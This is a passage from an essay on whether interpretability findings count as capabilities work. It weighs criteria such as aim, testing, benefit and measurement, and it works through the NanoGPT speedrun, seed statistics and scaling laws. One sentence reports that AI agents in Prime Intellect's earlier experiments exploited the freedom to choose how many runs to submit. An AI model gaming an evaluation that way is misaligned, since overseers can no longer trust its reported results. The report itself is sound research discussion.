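People in these discussions used four criteria for capabilities work: what the researcher was trying to achieve, whether she set out to test the improvement, how the expected safety benefit compares with the expected capabilities benefit, and whether measured capability rises along with measured safety.

A researcher knows her own aim when she has to decide, without having to forecast anything. Her aim also affects what she does next. Someone who wants to understand previous-token heads will return to them after seeing the loss curve, while someone who wants cheaper training will start tuning the shift. Chan argued that research aimed at one goal should normally advance that goal more than a related one, which makes aim a reasonable guide to results over many projects.

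Judging work by its aim can go badly wrong for an individual project. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rated highly. Alignment researchers helped develop it to get models to do what people want. One commenter on Leake's post argued that RLHF had let OpenAI turn its odd text predictors into a very widely useful product, and so had helped capabilities disproportionately. Another doubted that it had made so much difference. If the first commenter was right, a researcher who judged RLHF by its aim would have classified one of the field's biggest commercial advances as safety work.

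Other people can more easily verify whether a researcher tested an idea than what the researcher was aiming for, because test runs leave records. If Gao is right about what the field lacks, testing also turns a guess into something a company can use. Even a failed test produces useful information. In a further comment on whether people may share failed ideas, someone noted that sharing them saves others from spending time on the same ideas.

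Chan's own research shows where testing is a poor guide. He and several colleagues studied grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule behind them. When he looked back at what they had misunderstood, he wrote about weight decay, effective learning rates and badly scaled initial weights, all of which capabilities researchers also routinely adjust. Studying how a network learns requires training networks and watching the loss. Chan's phrase "going out of your way" presumably exempts such work, but applying it again requires knowing what the researcher was trying to find out.

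"Going out of her way" may also mean less as testing gets easier. A researcher hardly does so if she can ask an AI agent to repeat two training runs overnight. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that by April 2026 the speedrun's public history credited four recent contributions to AI agents.

Weighing the two expected benefits comes closest to what everyone in the argument cares about. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a LessWrong post, asks how much effort other people will put into exploiting the technique, and how the results would compare with a world in which the researcher had not published. The post separates small tweaks to existing designs from discoveries that lead to a new kind of design. Its author guesses that interpretability seldom helps with tweaks, because engineers can try them out faster than interpretability tools can guide them,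 though tools for visualising training may be an exception. The bigger danger is that the rest of the field notices a useful result and adopts interpretability as a better method than its current one. Even then, the effect could be smaller than it looks, since the same people would have made progress another way.

By that division, the invented shift is a tweak, while the use of induction heads to design H3 is closer to the larger danger. The induction-heads paper also shows how hard it is to make the estimate, because its main result mattered more to designers than its smeared keys did.

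"Difference" would describe this weighing more accurately than "ratio", the word people use. A result that saves safety researchers two minutes and brings dangerous systems one minute closer has a ratio of 2. A result that saves them twenty days and brings dangerous systems fifteen days closer has a ratio of only 1.33 but does far more good. Ratios also give absurd answers when a finding has no safety benefit. Suppose the researcher finds a bug that makes a popular training library slow. Reporting it would help capabilities slightly and safety not at all, so by its ratio the report would be about as bad as research can get, but hardly anyone would call it capabilities research.

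An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defines dangerous interpretability work as work that makes a system more capable without making it more aligned, but one of its rules of thumb counts any project that makes powerful models easier to train as dangerous. A commenter noticed the mismatch and asked whether the author wanted to weigh the effects on capability and alignment or to lay down principles. A paper on previous-token heads that includes the shift might well not count as dangerous under the definition, but it certainly would under the rule.

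Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wanted such judgements to rest on measurements instead of researchers' opinions. In a LessWrong discussion from around the time of Hyena, another participant claimed that nobody can easily separate capabilities from alignment in today's AI. Hendrycks answered that researchers can separate them by measurement, and should record both general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and a safety score, such as how reliably a method detects trojans (harmful behaviours hidden in a model). If the safety score improves and general capability does not, the method has no capabilities externality. He complained that without such measurements the field let researchers get away with "trust me", and that intuitions are a very unreliable guide in deep learning.

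Hendrycks's proposal works well for a method applied to a model, because the model can be scored with and without it, but less well for explanations and tools. The participant who had prompted his reply argued that good interpretability tools would also be good debugging tools, and that engineers would improve a model much faster if they could see what it computes. A debugging tool doesn't change any scores until someone uses it. Another participant offered Hyena as an example of interpretability research helping capabilities. Hendrycks had asked for a substantial state-of-the-art advance on which such research had a decisive influence, and Hyena's small-scale results didn't meet that standard. Hyena does show a limit of his measurements, because scores taken when the induction-heads paper appeared would not have shown that its main finding would become a test for new architectures.

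General scores can also mislead when a method makes models more useful without making them better at everything. Another commenter on Leake's post thought that RLHF had reduced capabilities, and pointed out that untuned models can play chess very well. RLHF would have lowered scores on a chess-based capability test while it was helping to sell chatbots.

### The invented shift under each criterion

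Suppose the hypothetical researcher sees her model reach the target loss early, then trains each version five more times only to find out whether the gain is real.

| Criterion | When she first sees the loss curve | After ten extra runs that confirm the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Not capabilities work | Capabilities work, at least for those ten runs |
| Testing | Not capabilities work | Capabilities work |
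| Ratio | Capabilities work if she publishes the shift alone, probably not if it belongs to her paper on heads | The same, with a larger benefit to capabilities |
| Measurement | Too uncertain to say | A small capability gain with no safety score to set against it |

Aim and ratio disagree most clearly if she publishes the shift by itself after seeing only the first curve. She wasn't looking for it, so judged by her aim, she has only done interpretability. But the three lines don't help anyone check a model, so any effect they have is on capabilities. The ratio depends on what else she publishes with them, so by that test the same three lines can be acceptable in one paper and not in another.

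The paper on heads fares less well when judged by measurement, because no standard safety score goes up when someone learns what previous-token heads are for. She could invent one, such as the share of heads whose role she can predict correctly, but other people would have to agree that it measures safety. The effect on capabilities is hard to measure too. A gain of 1.05 would barely change an exam score, and a model with 124 million parameters scores at about chance on many multiple-choice exams.

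Testing is the only criterion under which the ten extra runs change everything. The three lines of code are the same before and after, but afterwards she knows that they work. If she takes Chan's warning literally, she can avoid doing capabilities work by leaving the gain untested and mentioning it in one sentence of her paper. An engineer who reads the sentence can then do the ten runs himself. The rule keeps her from spending weeks on training recipes, but it gives her little help with the sentence. She also can't learn whether the gain is too small to worry about without the runs that the rule warns her against. (How many runs she would need is a separate matter.)

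### When measuring loss is part of the safety experiment

Now suppose she made the change to get a transformer whose circuits, the groups of components that carry out one task together, are easier for people to read instead. In the ordinary model, she has to disable eleven heads across four layers before it stops completing repeated sequences. With the shift, she has to disable only three heads in one layer. These numbers are invented too, but a drop like this is plausible because an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

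The circuits might be simpler only because the model has learned less, so she has to compare the two versions at the same loss. She also needs to know whether the readable version predicts text as well as the ordinary one, since developers are unlikely to adopt an architecture that makes their models much worse. She trains both versions several times and at several sizes, recording the loss throughout. The readable version reaches the target loss 5 per cent sooner.

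Judged by her aim, this is still safety research, but the two parts of Chan's rule lead to different conclusions. She has found a trick that is easy to apply and confirmed it in small and medium-sized experiments, so by his advice she should reconsider publishing it. But his warning sign, going out of one's way to test the trick, doesn't apply, because a competent reviewer would have sent the paper back if she had left out the loss.

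The benefits also become harder to weigh, because the faster training may be part of the safety benefit. Large developers are more likely to adopt the readable architecture if it saves them money, and adopting it might make their models easier to check. Leake could reply that they might take the saving and never look at the circuits. That would be a fair objection, since a company can train such a model without employing anyone to read its circuits. Whether faster training adds to safety therefore depends on what developers do with architectures that are easy to inspect, which a small experiment does not measure.

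In this case, Hendrycks's measurements would show improvements in both safety and general capability, but his test was whether safety improves without general capability improving. On a strict reading, the change would have a capabilities externality. She would need to decide how large a reduction in heads outweighs a 5 per cent saving in steps if she read the test more leniently. She could also use the measurements to look for a version that keeps the circuits simple without speeding up training, for example by using a smaller multiplier for the shift. If one exists, she can publish the result about readability without the faster recipe.

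### The 2025 dispute over speedrun tricks

In a 2025 LessWrong post, the speedrun contributor described the sixteen changes behind the latest records. These changes were clearly deliberate and would count as capabilities work under all four criteria. Commenters argued about whether work this small was worth objecting to, the same question Leake had raised.

One reader objected that LessWrong should not advance capabilities research for its own sake, "however trivially", and that posts of this kind were therefore worse the better they were done. A defender answered that the contest was famous, that competent organisations already knew about it, and that forecasters could learn from it, because progress had seemed to stop after the training time fell fifteenfold from 45 minutes, but then resumed. The objector replied that a post for forecasters could leave out nearly all the technical details.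 He did not object to discussing widely known tricks, but many of those in the post had appeared only in the contest's code repository.

The post added to what people could learn from the code, because its author explained each change, estimated its effect and ranked the changes by how widely he expected them to apply. If Gao is right that the field most needs to know which ideas work, that ranking may have been the most useful part for others building models.

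A second critic liked the post's honesty, because he thought too many posts were falsely presented as alignment work, and asked for the author's views on alignment. The author replied that he hoped to contribute by gaining a deep technical understanding of AI systems, and that capabilities work gave him the best feedback because he could see at once when an idea was bad. The critic thought this was part of the problem, since people make fast progress on whatever they can easily measure, and nobody has a comparable measure for alignment. He compared it to a field that learns to build ever faster machines while hardly learning to aim them. The critic had followed capabilities research closely for years for the sake of alignment, and had taken care not to write about it online.

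The author then defended himself by saying that he had come up with most of the improvements on his own, after about six months of tinkering with language models in his spare time, and that he assumed the large laboratories were far ahead. He compared debating the ethics of his post to debating whether an 11th-grade chemistry lab would encourage nuclear weapons.

Another commenter thought biology was a better comparison. A bright 11th-grader is very unlikely to contribute to a nuclear weapon, but biology is wide and shallow enough that a beginner might find something new. The commenter thought such a student should not try to grow a dangerous microbe that nobody has grown before, or publish the results, but that growing the common bacterium *E. coli* slightly better is fine. The commenter put the speedrun in the *E. coli* category, but advised the author to notice when his work approached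 something new that leading companies might use, especially if it went beyond using particular hardware more efficiently.

One of the sixteen changes shows how hard that is to notice. The author had added a small sigmoid gate to each attention head, closely related to the gate that Qiu and colleagues tested the same year and Alibaba built into Qwen3-Next. Alibaba did not need a hobbyist's post to develop its gate, which supports the author's belief that large developers already have such ideas. But a hobbyist working alone can also arrive at the kind of change a large developer puts into a released model. METR treats the contest as a small-scale version of real pretraining research, which fits poorly with the comparison to a school chemistry class.

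### What interpretability researchers count as success

Some interpretability researchers welcome training improvements, and Sharkey and colleagues count them among the field's goals. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford, uses such improvements to defend the field against critics. It says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3, and that the discovery of register tokens (extra tokens that give a network somewhere to store information) improved image models. It also claims that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and cites sustained study of attention, including attention sinks, as an example.

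The essay reaches that conclusion partly by counting informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability work, which would include the speedrun contributor puzzling over a web address. Under such a broad definition, almost any engineer who studies a model before changing it is doing interpretability, so the innovations that come from this kind of study are little evidence about the more specialised research that safety teams do. The claim about H3 is also less impressive than it sounds, since H3's advantage over an older design nearly vanished in the hybrids. Still, a researcher who shares the essay's view would put the shift in the abstract of her paper and would not consider it a side effect.

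Other researchers choose projects by how they might make advanced AI safer. One group on the Alignment Forum lists three main ways its work could do this: finding out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused, helping other areas of safety research, and preventing seriously misaligned actions. The list does not include making training cheaper. Chan wrote in 2024 that many people would be very interested if interpretability could significantly improve pretraining or suggest more efficient architectures, but he suspected that most researchers who worry about human extinction would not want to contribute to such improvements.

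A commenter in another discussion thought that the interpretability label was irrelevant. A researcher who strongly suspects that her result advances capabilities has a reason to withhold it, just as a nuclear physicist might withhold a result that could lead to a bomb. That reason would apply in any field, and it does not justify general nervousness about interpretability. The invented researcher has a specific reason for suspicion because she has seen the loss curve, but it is a weak reason because she ran each version only once and the gain was 5 per cent.

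## Testing a suspected improvement on small models

With only one run of each version, the hypothetical researcher can't tell whether chance alone would move the result by 50 steps or by 500. Much of this variation comes from the seed, a number that determines the random initial parameters and often the order of the training text. With a different seed, the same code reaches the target loss somewhat earlier or later. She also noticed the shift only because its curve looked good. If she looks at many curves in a year, the ones she notices will tend to be those that chance made look better.

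### Repeated runs

She fixes the target loss first, so that she can't later pick the loss at which the shift looks best. Then she trains each version with five seeds. Suppose the original model averages 10,000 steps and the shifted one 9,500, with a standard deviation of 100 steps in each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically stray by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{5}+\frac{100^2}{5}} \approx 63$$

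The difference is almost eight times as large, so luck with seeds hardly explains it.

Detecting a smaller gain takes many more runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ steps at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she needs roughly $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation. If σ is 100 steps, that is 4 runs for a difference of 200 steps, 16 for 100 and 64 for 50. She can rule out a large gain with a few runs, but she can hardly ever show that a gain is zero.

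The invented spread of 1 per cent is realistic. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a Yale course project in which three students tried to beat the NanoGPT speedrun record. Ten runs of the existing record code had a standard deviation of 0.00145 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Cutting the schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410 raised the average loss by 0.00375 nats. The spread between seeds was therefore equivalent to about 12 steps, or 0.8 per cent of the run.

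Running both versions with the same seeds and comparing them in pairs removes some of this noise. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set AI agents to work on the speedrun. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, notes that repeating a run with the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because GPUs are not deterministic. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so sharing a seed can reveal differences that unpaired runs would miss.

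As another precaution, the Yale students started each new component at a setting where it did nothing, so the modified model's first outputs were identical to the original's. Several of the implementations they built on had bugs, and without this check they couldn't tell a bug from a real effect. The invented researcher can do the same by starting all the multipliers *s* at zero.

### Equal tuning and the cost of a step

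So far she knows only that the shifted model trains faster at the learning rate she happened to be using, which may suit it better than the original. She tries the same five learning rates on both models. The shifted model does best at the old rate and still needs 9,500 steps. The original does better at a higher rate, where five new runs average 9,700 steps. The compute gain falls from 1.05 to 9,700 / 9,500, or about 1.02, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from training the original at a badly chosen learning rate.

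The five new runs matter because the search tends to pick a learning rate that had a lucky run. Even if all five learning rates were equally good, the best of five single runs would beat the average by about 116 steps.

Unequal tuning can also make a good idea look bad. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimiser, and the company doubted that every idea they dropped deserved to be dropped. The Yale students had a similar problem when they compared new, untuned learning-rate schedules with one that other people had tuned by hand. *Modded-nanogpt remixed*, a side project, tries to separate such effects by testing how much the Muon optimiser improves on the older AdamW when both start from a better baseline.

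A good baseline may already do what the new component is meant to do. When the Yale students added an explicit attention sink, it had no net effect because the heads were already using the start-of-text token as one.

The remaining gain could still vanish if the shift slows each step down, since the GPU has to read and write every vector once more. If each step takes 2 per cent longer, 9,500 steps take as much GPU time as 9,690 steps of the original model. The gain in GPU time is then 9,700 / 9,690, or 1.001. The remaining difference of ten steps is far smaller than the standard error of 63.

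The Yale students' successful change shows the same effect on real hardware. An attention head's output partly repeats information from the current token that the residual stream already carries. The students added a gate that removes a learned fraction of this repetition, using 36 new parameters and about 15 lines of code.

| Version tested by djdumpling, ten runs each | Scheduled steps | Training time | Validation loss |
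|---|---|---|---|
| Record code | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
| Record code with a shorter schedule | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 |
| New gate with a shorter schedule | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the gate's operations added back 1.09 seconds, about two-thirds of the saving. The net gain was 0.7 per cent. Another of their ideas, starting with short texts and lengthening them during training, made the steps faster, but the software had to recompile the model at each change of length, which took more time than the short texts saved.

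Finally, she repeats the comparison at two or three model sizes to see whether the gain shrinks, holds or grows. If she increases the training text in proportion to the model, going from 124 million parameters to 350 million takes about eight times the compute. Going down to 62 million takes only a quarter of the compute, so a smaller model is a practical second size to test. Even three sizes show only the direction of the trend, not whether it continues in models a thousand times larger.

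### The NanoGPT speedrun as a test bed

The speedrun applies many of these precautions in public. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) asks contestants to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed set of about 10.5 million tokens of held-back web text is 3.28 or lower. The main contest started with a 124-million-parameter model, and a second contest started with a 350-million-parameter model and a target of 2.92. The 3.28 target comes from a 45-minute reproduction of GPT-2 by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher.

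Contestants may change almost anything except the text and some compiler settings. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target of 3.28. If the true average were above 3.28, results that good would occur less than 1% of the time.

The organisers waive this requirement for changes that only make the same calculation run faster, which in theory don't affect the loss. In 2025 they accepted four records in a row under the waiver. One of the record holders later tested them statistically and found that at least two of the four, and probably all of them, had an average loss of 3.281. Jordan thought the cause was probably a change he had made to some constants in the output layer, which he had expected to help slightly. He let the records stand because the problem looked easy to fix.

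The standard of proof noticeably affects the results. Prime Intellect required its agents to complete eight runs on fixed seeds with an average below 3.27859. A recipe exactly at the target would pass this test about once in a thousand attempts. The public leaderboard for the optimiser contest had accepted a baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same baseline needed 3,290 under the stricter rule. That difference of 1.2 per cent is larger than the Yale students' gain.

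By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR. The Yale students reported 81.2 seconds in May. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed that the company's automated research system had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The June time is about 35 times faster than the starting point, although the organisers changed the timing rules slightly in the meantime.

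Most of the later steps were small. The smear module, the nearest real counterpart to the invented shift, cut the record from 2.565 minutes to 2.547, a 1.007x speedup. The attention gate, which is related to Alibaba's, saved 0.3 seconds. A 1.05x speedup from three lines of code would have been exceptional by then, which is a reason to suspect the baseline before believing the improvement.

A record shows that a program reaches the target in a certain time on certain hardware, but not that each part of the program helps. djdumpling reports p ≈ 0.0014 for the gate, which fits a test of the ten losses against 3.28. Compared with the old code at its full 1,440 steps, the gated model's loss is lower by only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The last two rows of the table are better evidence for the gate, because both versions train for 1,410 steps and the gated model's loss is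 lower by about ten standard errors. Prime Intellect found that one of its agents improved its own record recipe by about 20 steps by removing components that were hurting it.

With enough runs, a gain can also be statistically significant but too small to be worth having. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest, therefore requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, according to the *record submissions* page of its documentation.

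METR adds that the public record leaves out the ideas that failed. Jordan and colleagues accept that some of the speedrun's methods, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, probably won't work in much larger models. Others have at least worked in nanochat, Karpathy's small-model training code. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun.

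### Why the test can matter more than the idea

The Yale students worked on a couple of dozen ideas and got one record. In Prime Intellect's August experiment with 18 AI models, almost all of them found the same winning ideas, and the best stood out by how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline results on three seeds, used eight only when the result seemed to justify it, and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after one seed or mistook their own bugs for proof that an idea was bad. This supports Gao's view that untested ideas are plentiful. Finding the ones that work is expensive for people too. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

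A small calculation shows how a published test helps a reader. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that one idea in twenty of this kind gives a real gain, so the odds are 1 to 19. Trying an idea takes him a day, and a real gain is worth ten days of work, so an attempt is worthwhile if the probability of a real gain is above 10 per cent. His estimate is only 5 per cent, so he doesn't try the idea.

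Now suppose the researcher publishes a careful test that detects 80 per cent of real gains and passes only 1 per cent of useless changes. A pass is 80 times as likely if the gain is real, and Bayes' rule multiplies the engineer's odds by that factor:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{0.80}{0.01} = \frac{80}{19}$$

The probability of a real gain is now 80 / 99, or about 81 per cent. The next table adds two weaker kinds of evidence. One is a careless test, which has an untuned baseline and passes 10 per cent of useless changes. The other is a striking pair of single runs, which we assume is three times as likely when the gain is real as when it is not.

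| What the engineer reads | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of a real gain | Expected profit from trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea alone | 1 | 5% | −0.5 days |
| One pair of runs | 3 | 14% | +0.4 days |
| A careless test | 8 | 30% | +2.0 days |
| A careful test | 80 | 81% | +7.1 days |

The careful test turns an idea the engineer would ignore into one he would try at once. Gao's argument that untested ideas are worth little holds for the first row. But the researcher's accidental finding belongs in the second, where the engineer already has a slight reason to try it. If she mentions in passing that the shifted model reached the target sooner, she gives him some of the evidence a test would have supplied.

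These results depend on the invented costs. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run would value even a 2 per cent saving at far more than ten days of an engineer's time, so a 5 per cent chance of one might be worth a day's work. The company would still have more such ideas than people to try them, and a published test would lead it to try the shift first.

For complicated changes, knowing that something works may not be enough to reproduce it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code for a previous record and hints about the next one, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description. The agents of that time struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. The shift is much simpler than most speedrun records, so the test would be nearly all that a reader lacked.

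### The cost of not testing

If the researcher doesn't run the test because she considers it capabilities work, she has only her first estimate. She believes the gain is 1.05, but the real figure, after accounting for tuning and compute per step, is about 1.00. She may then cut the shift from her paper and lose her best experiment on previous-token heads to withhold a change that has no training benefit.

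Suppose twenty researchers are each keeping quiet about one promising pair of runs. If 14 per cent of such findings are real, as in the table, about three of the researchers have found a real improvement and seventeen have not. Withholding all twenty results might still be justified if the three gains were important enough, but none of the researchers knows whether her own result is real. They also don't learn how often such findings fail, so they remain prone to the overconfidence that Chan warned about.

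### Testing only enough to decide

A test for deciding what to disclose can be smaller than one for developing a good training recipe. The researcher only needs to know whether the gain is large enough to change what she does with the paper, not its exact size or the best multiplier for the shift.

She can start with the checks most likely to overturn the finding. Timing a few hundred steps of each version takes minutes and would reveal the 2 per cent slowdown. Next, she can retune the original model. If the gain remains after both checks, she can repeat the comparison with more seeds.

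Before the full comparison, the researcher would write down a threshold, a fixed number of runs and what she will do in each case. For example, she might publish normally if the 95 per cent range for the gain in GPU time lies entirely below a factor of 1.02, and otherwise treat the change as sensitive. In either case she would stop after those runs, without trying variants or larger models.

In the invented example, five runs of each version after tuning give a difference of 200 steps, with a 95 per cent range of about 54 to 346, or a gain in steps of between 1.006 and 1.037. Adjusting for the slower steps lowers this range to between 0.986 and 1.017. The upper end is just below her threshold, so she publishes. The whole test takes about 25 runs, including the first ten and the search for learning rates. An outsider looking at her computer's logs might struggle to tell this from an ordinary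 attempt to improve training.

She has to fix the number of runs in advance because repeated checking produces false results. If a change does nothing and she tests it at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one test shows a difference is about 14 per cent. Prime Intellect chose its eight fixed seeds partly because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose how many runs to submit. The researcher would be tempted to understate the gain because she wants to publish. She may stop as soon as the gain looks small, or put less effort into tuning the shifted model. A colleague with no stake in the paper could hold her to the rule.

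A small result would still apply only to the version she tested. The Yale students' change first failed, with an average loss of 3.2816, when they removed the repeated information at full strength in three layers. It passed after they let each head learn its own strength and extended the change to six layers. An AI company could improve the invented shift in a similar way, or find that it helps more in a larger model. She can set a lower threshold to allow for this, but then she needs more runs to get below it, and she learns more about how to use the shift from each one.

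If the gain is above the threshold, she has produced the evidence she was worried about. Nobody else can use it to speed up training while it stays in her notes. But if she publishes the shift, she can no longer honestly say that she hasn't tested its effect on training. If she says nothing about speed, a reader who knows how carefully she works may guess that she checked.

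## Whether gains on small models hold on large ones

A careful test on a 124-million-parameter model measures the compute gain at that size. AI companies train models thousands of times larger, where the same change may help less, equally or more. If the hypothetical researcher's gain of 1.05 had remained after retuning and timing, unlike in the last example, she would still want to know how large it would be when someone with far more compute applied her change to a larger model.

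### Constants and exponents

Researchers who train a series of models on growing budgets, with a well-chosen model size for each, usually find that the loss follows a simple curve, which they call a scaling law:

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant *a* scales the gap between the actual loss and *E*, and the exponent α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute increases.

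Take the researcher's small run as one unit of compute, and suppose her original model follows $1.9 + 1.4\,C^{-0.1}$. If the shift lowers the constant from 1.4 to 1.393 and leaves the exponent alone, the two models reach the same loss when

$$1.4\,C_{\text{old}}^{-0.1} = 1.393\,C_{\text{new}}^{-0.1}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{1.4}{1.393}\right)^{10} \approx 1.05$$

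The budget has cancelled out, so the gain is 1.05 for every model from hers to the largest. If the shift also changes the exponent, to α′, the budget stays in the formula:

$$\text{compute gain} = \left(\frac{1.4}{1.393}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C_{\text{old}}^{\,1-0.1/\alpha'}$$

The gain now grows with compute if α′ is above 0.1 and shrinks if it is below.

| Exponent with the shift | Gain at the tested size | At 8 times the compute | At 1,000 times | At 10 million times |
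|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.100 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.101 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.23 |

The three cases look identical at 124 million parameters. With the lowest exponent, the gain disappears at about 150 times the compute, or a model of 1.5 billion parameters if the training text grows in proportion, and beyond that the shift does harm. The last column is plausible. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Meta's largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens) took about twenty million times the compute of a 124-million-parameter run on 2.5 billion tokens.

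### Which past improvements grew with compute

Gundlach and colleagues examined the past decade's improvements, starting from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they swapped components in a small transformer, the combined efficiency gain over the LSTM was only a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers still left the total below 100.

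Perhaps the missing gains appear only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training series of transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They compared a modern transformer with a version that had four components replaced by older ones. The two had nearly the same scaling exponents, so the four newer components together behave like a change in the scaling law's constant. The LSTM's exponent was clearly worse, and it needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times to reach a harder one.

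They also calculated, without training any models, that one other gain grows with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice loses little efficiency at small compute budgets and progressively more at large ones, so correcting it helps large developers most.

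Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a typical large compute budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better split between parameters and text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two gains, which grow with scale, make up 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, where factors add up. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the work, summarised an earlier version and put the share of those two gains at 91 per cent for the larger budgets of 2025.

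The extrapolation is long, since the biggest transformer in the experiments had less than a quarter of the 124 million parameters in the invented researcher's model. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would also change the factor of 352 considerably. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that tuning LSTMs more thoroughly at every size might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown. Its appendix considers an extreme case where a better algorithm improves a model only if the developer has enough compute to exploit it. A sudden large improvement in algorithms would then achieve little until developers had built more computers. This is a useful warning for forecasters, but experiments on models with 29 million parameters can't establish how closely the extreme case matches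 reality.

The finding about ordinary components is more relevant to the shift, which resembles them far more than it resembles the invention of the transformer. It therefore seems a reasonable first guess that the shift gives the same gain at every model size. Two things weaken this guess. The experiment measured how the four components scaled as a group, so one component's growing gain could have hidden another's shrinking one. The field had also kept these components for years, and people tend to keep what works on large models, but the shift hasn't gone through that selection.

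The NanoGPT speedrun's records are less affected by this selection, and a member of the same group later analysed them in a LessWrong post. Contestants' changes had cut the number of operations needed by about 1.61x a year since GPT-2's release in 2019, close to the 1.58x that the earlier study implied for models of that size. The agreement is partly luck, because the two methods give total gains of 6.77x and 2.85x for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. The post found no speedrun change whose gain clearly grew with compute. When someone applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were slightly smaller than at 124 million. The post also describes tricks that work at only one model size, such as a particular adjustment to the learning rate, which fit none of the rows in the table above.

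### Optimisers after equal tuning

Optimisers have had the most thorough testing. The standard one for language models is AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients (how the loss changes as the parameter changes) and uses them to set its next adjustment. Many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

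They suspected that the papers had compared well-tuned new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. Several had used a training recipe from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could have claimed a speedup of 2 without contributing anything. Copying the same settings to every optimiser isn't fair either. Lion, one of the rivals, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW prefers about 0.1. (Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step.)

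Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. With this tuning, the fastest rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where the advantage no longer improved scores on standard benchmarks. By extrapolation, they predicted that Muon, one of the strongest rivals, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

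The best optimiser also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best when models saw about 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimisers overtook it with eight or more times as much text. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a comparison halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

Earlier studies had similar results. In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google retested many published changes to the transformer and found that most didn't meaningfully help. Wen and colleagues cite a study from the same year that traced most claimed optimiser speedups to unequal tuning. If these were the only results, the invented researcher could reasonably expect her 1.05 to disappear in a large model.

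### Muon

Yet Muon, the optimiser that Wen and colleagues expected to fall behind, has been used to train models with a trillion parameters. Jordan and colleagues developed it in 2024 while trying to train GPT-2-sized models faster in the speedrun.

AdamW treats a matrix of parameters as a long list of separate numbers. Muon treats it as a matrix. At each step it averages recent gradients into a matrix *M*, which one can break down into a set of directions, each with its own strength:

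$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The strengths are the entries of the diagonal matrix Σ. A few directions usually dominate, and an ordinary update would mostly follow those. Muon updates the parameters with $UV^{\top}$ instead, which gives every direction the same strength. Computing *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates their product by repeating a short formula five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

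The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

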